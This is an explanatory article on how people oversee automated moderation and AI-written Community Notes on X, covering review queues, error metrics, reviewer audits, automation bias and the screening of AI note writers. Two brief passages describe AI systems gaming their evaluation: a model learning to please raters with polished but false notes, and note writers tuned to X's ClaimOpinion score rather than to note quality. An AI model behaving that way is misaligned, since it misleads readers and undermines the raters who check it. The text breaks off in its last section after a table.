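# Human oversight of automated content moderation and AI-written corrections

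## Automated moderation, automated correction and the place of human review

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts a social media platform removes, restricts, labels or leaves alone. The largest platforms use classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to sort posts into categories, to scan what users upload and then leave it up, take it down or send it to a person. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram.

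Since 2025 software has also written corrections, which are short statements, shown beside a post, that a claim in it is false or lacks context. The best-documented case is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers propose short, sourced notes on posts, and other volunteers, called raters, judge whether each note is helpful. An AI note writer is a software account that proposes notes through X's public interface. Its notes, like everyone else's, become visible to all users only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that the notes are helpful.

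Moderation software and correction software both make mistakes, so platforms have people oversee them. Systems vary a good deal in the stage at which those people are involved, what they can see and who checks their work.

### Decisions and corrections

A moderation decision applies a platform's own rules to a post, so the owner of a removed photograph can argue that the rule does not cover it or that the rule is a bad one. A correction leaves the post up and makes a factual claim, such as that a video is three years old or that a figure leaves out half the budget, and that claim can be false. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that dated an incident involving the US immigration agency ICE to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", although Trump was serving a second term at the time. Raters kept the note from appearing. If they had approved it,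 the platform would have published its own error as a correction.

The power to correct content and the power to remove it can belong to different people. Fact-checking organisations that worked with Meta in the United States wrote corrections for years, and critics accused them of censorship. But as PolitiFact, one of those organisations, pointed out, they never had the power to take anything down, and Meta made every removal itself.

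Labels fall between moderation and correction, since a label such as "altered video" is both a platform's decision and a factual claim. The Oversight Board prefers labels to removal when the harm is that viewers are misled, as with a video of Joe Biden edited to loop a few frames. It rejects labels for sexual deepfakes of real people because sharing and viewing the images is itself harmful, and a truthful label does not undo that harm.

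### One post, from detection to record

Suppose a user posts a video of a flooded street and writes that a dam failed this morning. The clip is three years old and comes from another country.

The first step is detection. A moderation classifier scores the video against the platform's rules, and user reports may add to the score. Notes start when people on X press a button to request one, or ask Grok, X's chatbot, under the post whether it is true. X sorts these posts into feeds for AI note writers. Feeds that require more requests provide more certainty but receive posts later. In June 2026, the typical post was about ten hours old when it reached the narrowest feed, which requires the most requests, and about three hours old when it reached the widest. These figures come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026),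 a paper by the team that runs Community Notes.

Next, the classifier picks one of its three options. The AI note writer searches the web, finds the older upload and drafts two sentences with a link. It declines to write a note if the post needs no correction or it can't find a good source.

The moderation case may then go to a paid reviewer, employed by the platform or a contractor, or it may get no human review. The draft note always goes to raters, and in practice it needs about ten ratings before it can become visible. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, found that the vast majority of notes, whether written by people or machines, never collect enough ratings for a verdict.

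Publication follows. The video disappears, or the note appears beneath it with the status "Currently Rated Helpful".

The owner of a removed video can then appeal, and raters can keep rating a visible note, which may lose its status as a result. Both processes leave a record. X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, and the R Street Institute based its whole study on those files. For removals in the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons and to file it in a public database.

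A person checks a note before it is published, but often reviews a removal only afterwards, if the content's owner appeals.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each case before it takes effect. Community Notes is designed to work this way, with no note reaching the public without raters' votes, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This limits output to what people have time to review, and a good note that nobody rates is never published. Requiring approval also does not guarantee careful review. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, and someone who approves hundreds of suggestions a day has many opportunities to make this mistake.

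A person can instead step in on some cases while the machine settles the rest. The outcome then depends heavily on the rule that picks the cases. In one of its earliest decisions, the Oversight Board examined an Instagram picture from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allow nudity for that purpose, and the words "Breast Cancer" stood at the top of the image in Portuguese, but a nudity classifier removed it anyway. Meta later changed its systems to detect such signals. The change did not make reviewers any better at the job, but over 30 days in early 2023 it sent them an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

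The third option is for people to judge a sample of past decisions, measure how often the machine was right, and change or halt it if the results are poor. They no longer decide most live cases. A sample can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but it doesn't help a user whose post was wrongly removed and not included in the sample.

Platforms mix these arrangements, and the mix at Meta is changing quickly. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, while experts would evaluate the systems and people would still make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to an Axios story cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta employees warn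 AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting, says Meta planned to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. One insider complained that there was too little oversight for such a fast change. In November, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reported that employees had told the Guardian that review teams were down to two-thirds or half of their former size and that harmless posts were being removed. Meta rejects these accounts and cites its own tests. Neither side's evidence settles how well the new arrangement works, because the anonymous staff see only the failures that reach them and the company chooses which tests to publicise.

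The digital rights group EFF wants automation to flag and prioritise posts, and human moderators to interpret context and decide every appeal.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless post that the system acts against, like the breast cancer picture. A false negative is a violation that the system misses. The Oversight Board's example is a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems missed the call to suicide, and Meta at first left the post up. The Board later overturned that decision.

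Precision and recall summarise these errors. Precision is the share of enforcement decisions that were correct under the platform's own rules. Recall is the share of all violating items that the system caught. The numbers below are invented.

| | Breaks the rules | Does not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System removes the post | 150 | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| System leaves the post up | 50 (false negatives) | 9,700 | 9,750 |
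| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision here is 150 out of 250, or 60 percent. Recall is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. The system also judged 98.5 percent of all posts correctly, but violations are so rare that a system that removed nothing would score 98 percent, so overall accuracy is of very little use for judging performance.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the platform sets the classifier to remove only posts that it rates as very likely violations, it might remove 120 posts, 108 of them correctly. Precision rises to 90 percent and recall falls to 54 percent. The better setting depends on whether a wrongly removed post or a missed violation does more damage, which no formula can determine.

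Precision is also much easier to check, because a reviewer can go back through the 250 removals. The 50 missed violations are scattered among 9,750 posts, and a random sample of 200 of those posts would contain about one violation.

Published figures are seldom this clear. Dupré quotes Meta's claim that its new models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more actual violations. The second figure concerns recall, but the new recall can't be calculated without a starting point. In the table, finding 10 percent more would lift recall from 75 to 82.5 percent, while a system that had caught only 40 of the 200 violations would go from 20 to 22 percent. EFF cites leaked Meta documents as saying that algorithms built to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content "77 percent of the time". This could describe either of two very different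 systems, both bad. It could mean that 77 of every 100 harmless Arabic posts were deleted, or that 77 of every 100 deletions were wrong, which is a precision of 23 percent.

"False positive" and "false negative" can even swap meanings. Miller and colleagues describe a model that discards posts unlikely to earn a helpful note, so that no one wastes effort on them. They use "recall" for the share of such posts that the model discards, and "false positive" for a discarded post that later earned a note. For the corrections readers see, a false positive is more naturally a visible note that is wrong or needless, and a false negative is a misleading post with no note.

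### How platforms got here

For years, paid reviewers and outside experts did the human review. Meta sent much of its review work to contractors, some of them in Kenya. In 2016 it began a programme in which independent fact-checking organisations examined Facebook posts, and in 2019 it extended this to Instagram, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025). Meta set the programme's limits and exempted politicians' speech. Twitter turned to volunteers instead in January 2021 with Birdwatch, a pilot for US users. Volunteers wrote notes on posts and rated each other's notes, which appeared only on a separate site while Twitter tested whether people found them helpful. In November 2022 the company renamed the system Community Notes and began to show highly rated notes under posts.

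In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States and copy X's model, as Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported. The midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote under the new system, notes Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*. X, meanwhile, announced in July 2025 that it would let AI write notes, saying that humans were "still in charge", as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. It admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September. In February 2026 it added collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies this process. The R Street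 Institute counted 93 notes from AI note writers in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In the first three weeks of May, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes. The largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X's own Community Notes team, runs under several accounts and produced 52 percent of the notes that reached helpful status in June. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, likewise traced the six dominant AI note writers to X itself. Within a year of X opening the interface to outsiders, it was used mostly by the platform's own software, with volunteer raters as the check on it.

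### Where checking stops

Raters can also be wrong, a problem that X's staff and academic co-authors raised before the first AI note appeared. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI could write notes but only people should rate them. They warned that a model that learns to please raters may produce polished but false notes, and that the volume of notes could exhaust the volunteers. One remedy they suggest is to give raters AI help, for instance two models that argue for and against a note while the rater decides. They concede that these assistants could err in the same way as the note writers, which means that someone would have to check the assistants too.

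Adding layers of review helps only if the layers make different mistakes. The Decoder reports that Meta's moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. The models are therefore likely to repeat mistakes that reviewers made consistently, and a checker with the same training may well miss them.

Every system therefore stops checking somewhere, and the choice of where to stop needs a justification. X stops when raters who usually disagree agree on a note. Their agreement is a good reason to trust the note to the extent that such agreement tracks accuracy, which researchers can test. Meta has said it will deploy its new systems once they consistently outperform its current methods. But counting mistakes requires a set of correct answers, and the statement that Dupré quotes does not explain who supplied them. The Santa Clara Principles, a civil-society standard that EFF endorses,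 permit automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy, but do not specify a figure.

A single figure would probably be a mistake, because errors differ in how much harm they do and how easily they can be reversed. A wrong note under the flood video misleads readers until raters vote it down, but a wrong report to the police can start an investigation that no later vote can undo. Whether to report something to the police is one of the few decisions that Meta still reserves for people.

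## How paid reviewers receive cases and are themselves checked

Software selects and orders the cases that paid reviewers see, and it may show them its own predicted answer. Reviewers' mistakes therefore depend partly on how engineers set up that software. To judge the quality of its human decisions, a platform has to examine the queue as well as the reviewers.

### From score to queue

Routing usually starts with a classifier's score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. The platform sets two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, say 0.95, without human review, and leaves up posts that score below the lower one, say 0.60. Posts that score between the two go to reviewers, as do many posts that users report.

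The thresholds for sending posts to reviewers have to match the number of cases the reviewers can handle. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 3,000 posts a day score between the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.95, and that the team has 40 hours a day and needs a minute per case. It can judge 2,400 posts a day, so the backlog grows by 600 a day unless the platform changes something. The platform can pay for ten more hours of review a day, raise the lower threshold to 0.70 and leave up some violations that a reviewer would have caught, or reduce the upper threshold to 0.90 and remove some harmless posts that a reviewer would have kept.

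A score is a good guide for routing only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten posts scored 0.9 break the rule. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this kind of routing at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. Their model judged 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer as its confidence. Over the whole set, the model was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority vote of crowdworkers 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the model was right 60.5 percent of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3 percent. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

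That is a gain of about 30 correct answers. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so a platform should expect a somewhat smaller gain on new cases. Still, the people improved the outcome despite being worse than the machine overall, because they handled only the cases where the machine was weak.

Routing fails when the software is confident but wrong, because the case never reaches a reviewer. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a hate speech system in which three language models judge each post and people see only the posts on which the models disagree. In a test, the models agreed on 143 posts but were wrong on 31 of them (22 percent), and the system had no way to correct those errors. Many of the 31 were probably hard for native speakers too, so human review would not have corrected all of them.

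Meta also uses language models to remove posts from review queues when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless, according to TechRound's summary of the company's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025. This saves reviewers a lot of dull work, but it also means they can't notice when the models wrongly judge a post harmless.

### Order and waiting time

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes in unusual detail how Facebook's queues worked at the time. QUEST is a simulator the company's engineers built to test changes before making them. The published charts use simulated data and hide their scales, so they show the direction of an effect but seldom its size.

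In that system, a user report or a classifier flag creates a "job", and one post can lead to several. Software places each job in a queue by language, region and suspected violation, then offers it to a reviewer with the right skills. The reviewer clears the post, acts against it or passes the job to someone else. A decision can take seconds or many minutes.

Facebook did not have to work through a queue in order of arrival. One formula that the engineers tested was:

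priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the estimated probabilities that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Take a post with 10,000 predicted views, a 0.5 probability of being about health and a health weight of 4. If the other two terms are small, its priority is 20,000, and it goes ahead of an ordinary post with 15,000 predicted views. In the simulation, higher weights meant that reviewers covered more of the favoured topics and fewer widely seen posts overall. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage, with a modest reduction in coverage of widely seen posts.

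The engineers wanted to rank jobs by how many bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the time it took, which depends on predicted views, severity and handling time. Severity is harder to include because nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has reviewed it. The ranking therefore has to use a classifier's estimate, and posts that the classifier underrates wait longer for review.

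Makhijani and colleagues also simulated a staffing change that moved one queue to an office in Texas:

| | Reviewer hours available | Hours spent on jobs | Share of time in use | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

Reviewers' idle time fell from 59 hours to 7, which left little slack to absorb sudden bursts of work. As a result, the average job took more than 22 minutes instead of about three. A manager who looked only at how busy the reviewers were would miss this delay and call the change an improvement. For a post that is spreading quickly, the delay may matter more than whether the decision is correct.

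If reviewers always take cases from the highest-ranked queue first, cases in lower-ranked queues can go unreviewed. The engineers compared this strict ranking with a rule that reserved 40 percent of assignments for a lower-ranked group of queues. Strict ranking produced more value when there were few reviewers, but the 40 percent rule produced more when there were more reviewers.

Language makes the shortage worse because reviewers can only check posts in languages they read. In a 2022 case before the Oversight Board, Meta had wrongly removed a post that reported on an organisation it bans, and the staff who recheck likely mistakes never got to it. Meta attributed this to the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers on that team and to its software, which had given the post a lower priority score than others in the queue. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the user's appeal.

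### Checking the people

The simplest way to check a reviewer is to have a second person judge the same item. If the two disagree, a third person or a specialist decides. In the DeepMind study, a single crowdworker was right 75.1 percent of the time on average, while the majority vote of about five or six raters per sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. The majority was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the sentences. Facebook went further with CLARA, a statistical system that, according to Makhijani and colleagues, used reviewers' decisions to estimate how often they made each kind of mistake and so combined several verdicts more accurately.

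A platform can also test reviewers with cases that experts have already settled. The software mixes these cases into the ordinary queue, and the platform scores each reviewer against the experts' answers. The method works only while reviewers can't recognise the test cases, and the scores are no more reliable than the answer key. Jain and colleagues reasonably took their key from other high-quality human raters, but a "correct" rating is then one that matches those raters. Where a rule leaves room for judgement, a reviewer can lose marks for a defensible reading.

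In a calibration session, reviewers judge the same cases separately and then discuss their disagreements with a policy specialist. This should make the team more consistent. But if the specialist has misread a rule, the whole team learns the same misreading, and double review will no longer expose it.

In blind re-review, the platform hides the first verdict from the second reviewer, who might otherwise simply go along with it. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, a short paper from Google, propose but do not run tests of whether seeing earlier verdicts affects reviewers in a given operation. The cleanest test is to show earlier verdicts to one group of reviewers, hide them from another and compare the results. Auditors who can't interfere with live work can instead use past records to compare how performance changed over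 the same period in a team whose procedure changed and a similar team whose procedure did not. Any extra change in the first team's performance is the estimated effect of the new procedure, provided that the two teams would otherwise have changed alike.

### How much agreement is enough

When two reviewers judge the same items, their agreement rate can greatly overstate how consistently they identify rare violations. Suppose reviewers A and B each mark 50 of the same 1,000 items as violating, but only 20 items are marked by both. They agree on 94% of all items, but on only 20 of the 80 that at least one of them marked.

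| | B: violating | B: not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A: not violating | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 940 items, or 94 percent, but almost all of these are items that none of them marked as violating. Of the 80 items that at least one reviewer marked as violating, they agree on only 20.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

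kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If A and B had each marked 50 items as violating at random, the probability that both marked a given item as violating would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the probability that both marked it as harmless would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. Observed agreement was 0.940, so kappa is (0.940 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), which is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

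Kappa itself depends on how common violations are. Suppose A and B disagree on 60 of 1,000 items, but in a queue where each marks 500 as violating. Agreement is still 94 percent, but chance agreement drops to 50 percent and kappa rises to 0.88. A manager can't conclude from these figures that the reviewers were more careful in this queue. Kappa is safer for comparing reviewers on the same queue than for comparing a spam team with a hate speech team.

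Yang and colleagues add a way to find where reviewers disagree. They used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, on a synthetic data set in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.475 overall and ranged from 0.65 down to 0.09 for individual questions. A value as low as 0.09 suggests that the question is badly designed, in which case it should be rewritten, and retraining the reviewers would waste money. The paper also suggests testing whether each answer has any bearing on the final verdict, and whether some review teams have higher error rates than others. Because the data are synthetic, the numbers illustrate the method but don't measure how well Google's reviewers agree.

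Reviewers can also agree on a wrong decision. In one Oversight Board case, two reviewers both read a post as praise for a terrorist organisation. Meta later accepted that the post was permitted reporting, reversed the strike against the user and restored the post. Meta told the Board it could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed this kind of post, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the content. Without recorded reasons, nobody can tell whether the reviewers misread the post or the rule, and the two problems need different remedies.

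### Escalation: the Pakistani parliament speech

When ordinary reviewers can't settle a case, a platform can escalate it to staff who have more time and know more about the policy, the language or the country. In May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a speech in parliament. The speaker, a politician from Balochistan, said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", as translated in Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He counted himself among the guilty and compared the hangings to an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile.

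According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September, creating a report each time. Reviewers on the general queues looked at two of these reports. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second decided that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

Meta had an exception for posts that share threats in order to inform people about them. At the time, the exception appeared only in the internal guidance for reviewers, so the outlet could not have known about it, but the second reviewer could have applied it.

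The post then went to Meta's policy and subject experts, who cleared it. They reasoned that a news outlet was reporting on a matter of public importance and that the politician was exaggerating to make a political point. Meta told the Board that it is hard to tell credible threats from heated rhetoric at scale, and that its expert teams consider context in more detail. Much of that context was in the rest of the ten minutes, which a reviewer on a general queue may well not have had time to watch. The Board upheld Meta's decision in April 2024.

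The post was escalated because the outlet's account was part of cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an extra level of review, and not because the two reviewers disagreed. It stayed up while it waited. An ordinary user who posted the same video would presumably have had it removed after the second reviewer's verdict, during the run-up to a national election. Escalating every split decision would treat users more evenly, but it would be expensive, since A and B in the kappa example disagreed on 60 of every 1,000 items.

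Escalation does not guarantee a quick or undisputed answer either. The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) concerns a video in which viewers could identify the victims. Meta at first left it up. The case later reached in-house staff with language, market and policy expertise, and the policy team removed the video. By then 18 months had passed and the video had 21.8 million views. A majority of the Board nevertheless thought the removal was wrong, because the public interest in the reporting outweighed the possible harm to the victims and their families. The Board also questioned whether Meta had enough resources to review videos in Urdu.

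### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

All of these arrangements depend on people rejecting the wrong suggestions they see. *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions and their judgements came to match the software's. Recent experiments have had more mixed results. Most tested crowdworkers on fact-checking or labelling, so they are indirect evidence about professional moderators.

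In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were true. Some had only the source PDF, some also saw passages that software had retrieved from it, and some saw an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster without making them less accurate. They accepted the AI's answers more often with the explanation than with the PDF alone, and less often with the passages. The explanation also raised their trust in the AI that had produced the answer, though they did not trust the explanation itself more than the PDF or the passages.

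In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict and certainty score, and participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Depending on their group, they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or neither. The researchers varied whether the model was right and how certain it was. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the model's verdict and asking for more research.

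Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the AI more relied on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

In an early trial of the same study, the researchers asked only a handful of participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. Participants tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. If this holds more widely, a platform could reduce automation bias by asking reviewers "does this post break the rule?" instead of "is the software right?", and by giving them time to answer.

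Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI help on the sentences where their model's confidence was lowest. Raters relied too much on the model when they saw its label, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence made them more accurate where the model was right and no less accurate where it was wrong, and raised the combined accuracy of people and machine from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them most strongly towards an answer made them less accurate. Professional reviewers have far more practice than crowdworkers, so a tool that helps in a short trial could be useless or harmful a few months later, and the platform would need to test it again.

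The largest of these experiments did not involve posts at all. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. In fact the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. How many people noticed depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
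|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the written rules of the task | 31% |

Moderation errors often resemble the last row, because a reviewer can find them only by comparing the post with a written policy. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31 percent may reflect a hard task as much as deference to the machine. Beck and colleagues attribute the low scores on some tables to real difficulty or ambiguity.

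The researchers also tested several remedies. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. Participants who had to type in the right number after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy did not suffer. Attitude to AI mattered more than either remedy. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI. People who spent longer on the task caught more errors, once the researchers had allowed for other differences, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Giving reviewers more time per case may therefore help, but this study gives little reason to expect much from extra time alone.

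Automation bias probably depends partly on who does the reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that language model suggestions swayed crowdworkers who were labelling ambiguous material, but it leaves open whether experts would have resisted them better.

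Paid moderators fall between the two groups. They know the rules, but many have quotas and little time. *Power Echoes* cites research which found that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement, and that moderators may concentrate on some kinds of bad content while becoming less sensitive to others. Automation bias is therefore a risk for them, but there is no good basis for putting a single number on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that automation bias in general appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

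### Fewer reviewers

Platforms are meanwhile cutting the workforce that does this checking. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that Meta, which had long paid moderators from companies such as Accenture, would rely less on outside vendors. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that by August, layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain were affecting hundreds of workers as the platforms turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that TikTok was still cutting moderators in November and that workers it had fired were fighting back.

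The cuts at Meta may also be deeper than Dupré's account of teams at two-thirds or half strength suggests. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the original Guardian story as reporting that some teams were cut by half or two-thirds, so the worst-hit teams kept only a third of their staff.

Meta argues for the change on the grounds that the software does the job better. It said in March that in early tests its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In one quite persuasive example, the software recognised an account takeover from a login at a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a person reviewing the account. Computers are good at connecting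 scattered signals like these, but such cases are weaker evidence of how well they judge satire or a speech that calls for hangings. The comparison also depends on how well the human teams were working, and Meta controls their training, their workload and the languages they cover.

Fewer reviewers could eventually weaken the software too, since it learns from their past decisions, including those on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training and testing the software. The article also says Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had reportedly been using, to its own model, Muse Spark. Error rates measured on one model do not carry over to another, so people need to check the new model's decisions after such a switch.

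### Reviewing cases or reviewing the system

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that, with so few reviewers available, platforms should stop assigning them to individual cases. The two point out that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and that even the fraction users contest would overwhelm any realistic workforce. Reviewers who must rush through such a load, they argue, will mostly rubber-stamp the software's decisions.

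Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-paid group of experts study representative samples of decisions. These experts would need to see what triggered each flag, and their corrections would go back into the system. If a classifier keeps confusing news about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, a reviewer who restores one news report fixes only that error, but an expert who identifies the features that separate the two can prevent many future errors.

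Griffin and Stallman also think that EU law allows this. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. They read this as a duty to supervise the complaint system, which doesn't necessarily require a person to look at every complaint.

A better system next month does not help someone whose post was removed today. That person may know something the classifier could not, such as who is in a photograph or what a phrase means locally, and needs to be able to tell someone. EFF wants humans to decide every appeal and wants users to be able to provide context when they appeal. Samples may also include very little content in languages with few speakers.

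Griffin and Stallman reply that a quick glance from a badly paid worker on the other side of the world does little for anyone's dignity. But they say users who lose their whole account should be able to talk to a human being about it, except in narrow cases such as spam accounts.

The experiments support part of each position. People missed most of the errors that required them to apply written rules, which weakens the case for relying on routine human review to correct mistakes. But people did better than the machine on cases where its confidence was low, so individual review can be worth its cost when the platform chooses the cases well.

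The remaining dispute is mainly about the removal of single posts. Griffin and Stallman seem right that careful individual review of a hidden comment is a poor use of scarce experts. The Pakistani speech is harder to fit into their scheme. The exception would not have covered it because the outlet risked losing only one video, not its account, yet users had shared that video about 20,000 times before an election. Reach and public interest would be a better test of who gets an expert's attention than the severity of the penalty, and a fairer one than membership of cross-check.

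## How AI-written notes are screened before raters see them

Human attention is as scarce on Community Notes as in any moderation queue, and its raters are unpaid and can ignore any note. An AI note writer can draft thousands of notes a day. X therefore restricts which accounts may submit notes and how many they may submit, and the people who run AI note writers add their own filters. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, describe these filters as they stood in June 2026.

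Screening also matters because a note can do harm before anyone approves it. In October 2025, an AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that dated an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The video was new, and raters never approved the note. Screenshots of the draft still spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

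### Admission

To run an AI note writer, a developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and is not already a Community Notes contributor. X limits each note to 280 characters and requires a source link and a category for the problem, such as "factual error". The software must also mark whether its source is trustworthy.

New accounts start in a test mode, in which the public can't see their notes. To leave it, an account has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes:

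- At least 95 percent of the notes must have links that load, so two of the 50 may fail.
- An abuse classifier must clear at least 98 percent, so one may fail.
- A model called ClaimOpinion must score enough of the notes well. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim and leaves opinion out.

X bases the ClaimOpinion pass marks on the scores of past notes that earned helpful status. At least 15 of an applicant's 50 notes must score above the bottom 20% of those helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score as low as the bottom 5%. If an applicant's notes scored like past helpful notes, about 40 would be above the first mark and two or three below the second, so much weaker writers can still pass.

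Few applicants fail. Of the 65 accounts that started, 13 submitted fewer than 50 notes. Of the other 52, 47 passed and five failed, all on ClaimOpinion. Of the 47 that passed, 32 published notes for raters and 15 did not.

Screening admitted some weak AI writers. The R Street Institute found that only 32 percent of the verdicts on one admitted account's notes and 46 percent on another's were favorable, compared with 68.5 percent for human writers. It suggested that X suspend accounts that keep performing badly.

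Developers can also see a draft's ClaimOpinion score before they submit it, through a function documented in X's *Evaluate Community Notes*. They can generate several drafts and submit the one that scores best. This improves the notes to the extent that the score tracks quality, but it also lets developers tune an AI writer for a high score rather than for good notes.

### Feeds and quotas

The feeds of requested posts come in four sizes, and which ones a writer can use depends on its record. X fills these feeds partly based on how users' earlier requests turned out.

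| Feed | Signal from users | Posts per day | Needed for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | Admission only |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, no more than 10% rated not helpful |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | Same as Large |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as asking Grok whether the post is true | 24,389 | Same as Large, plus a net 100 helpful notes in 90 days |

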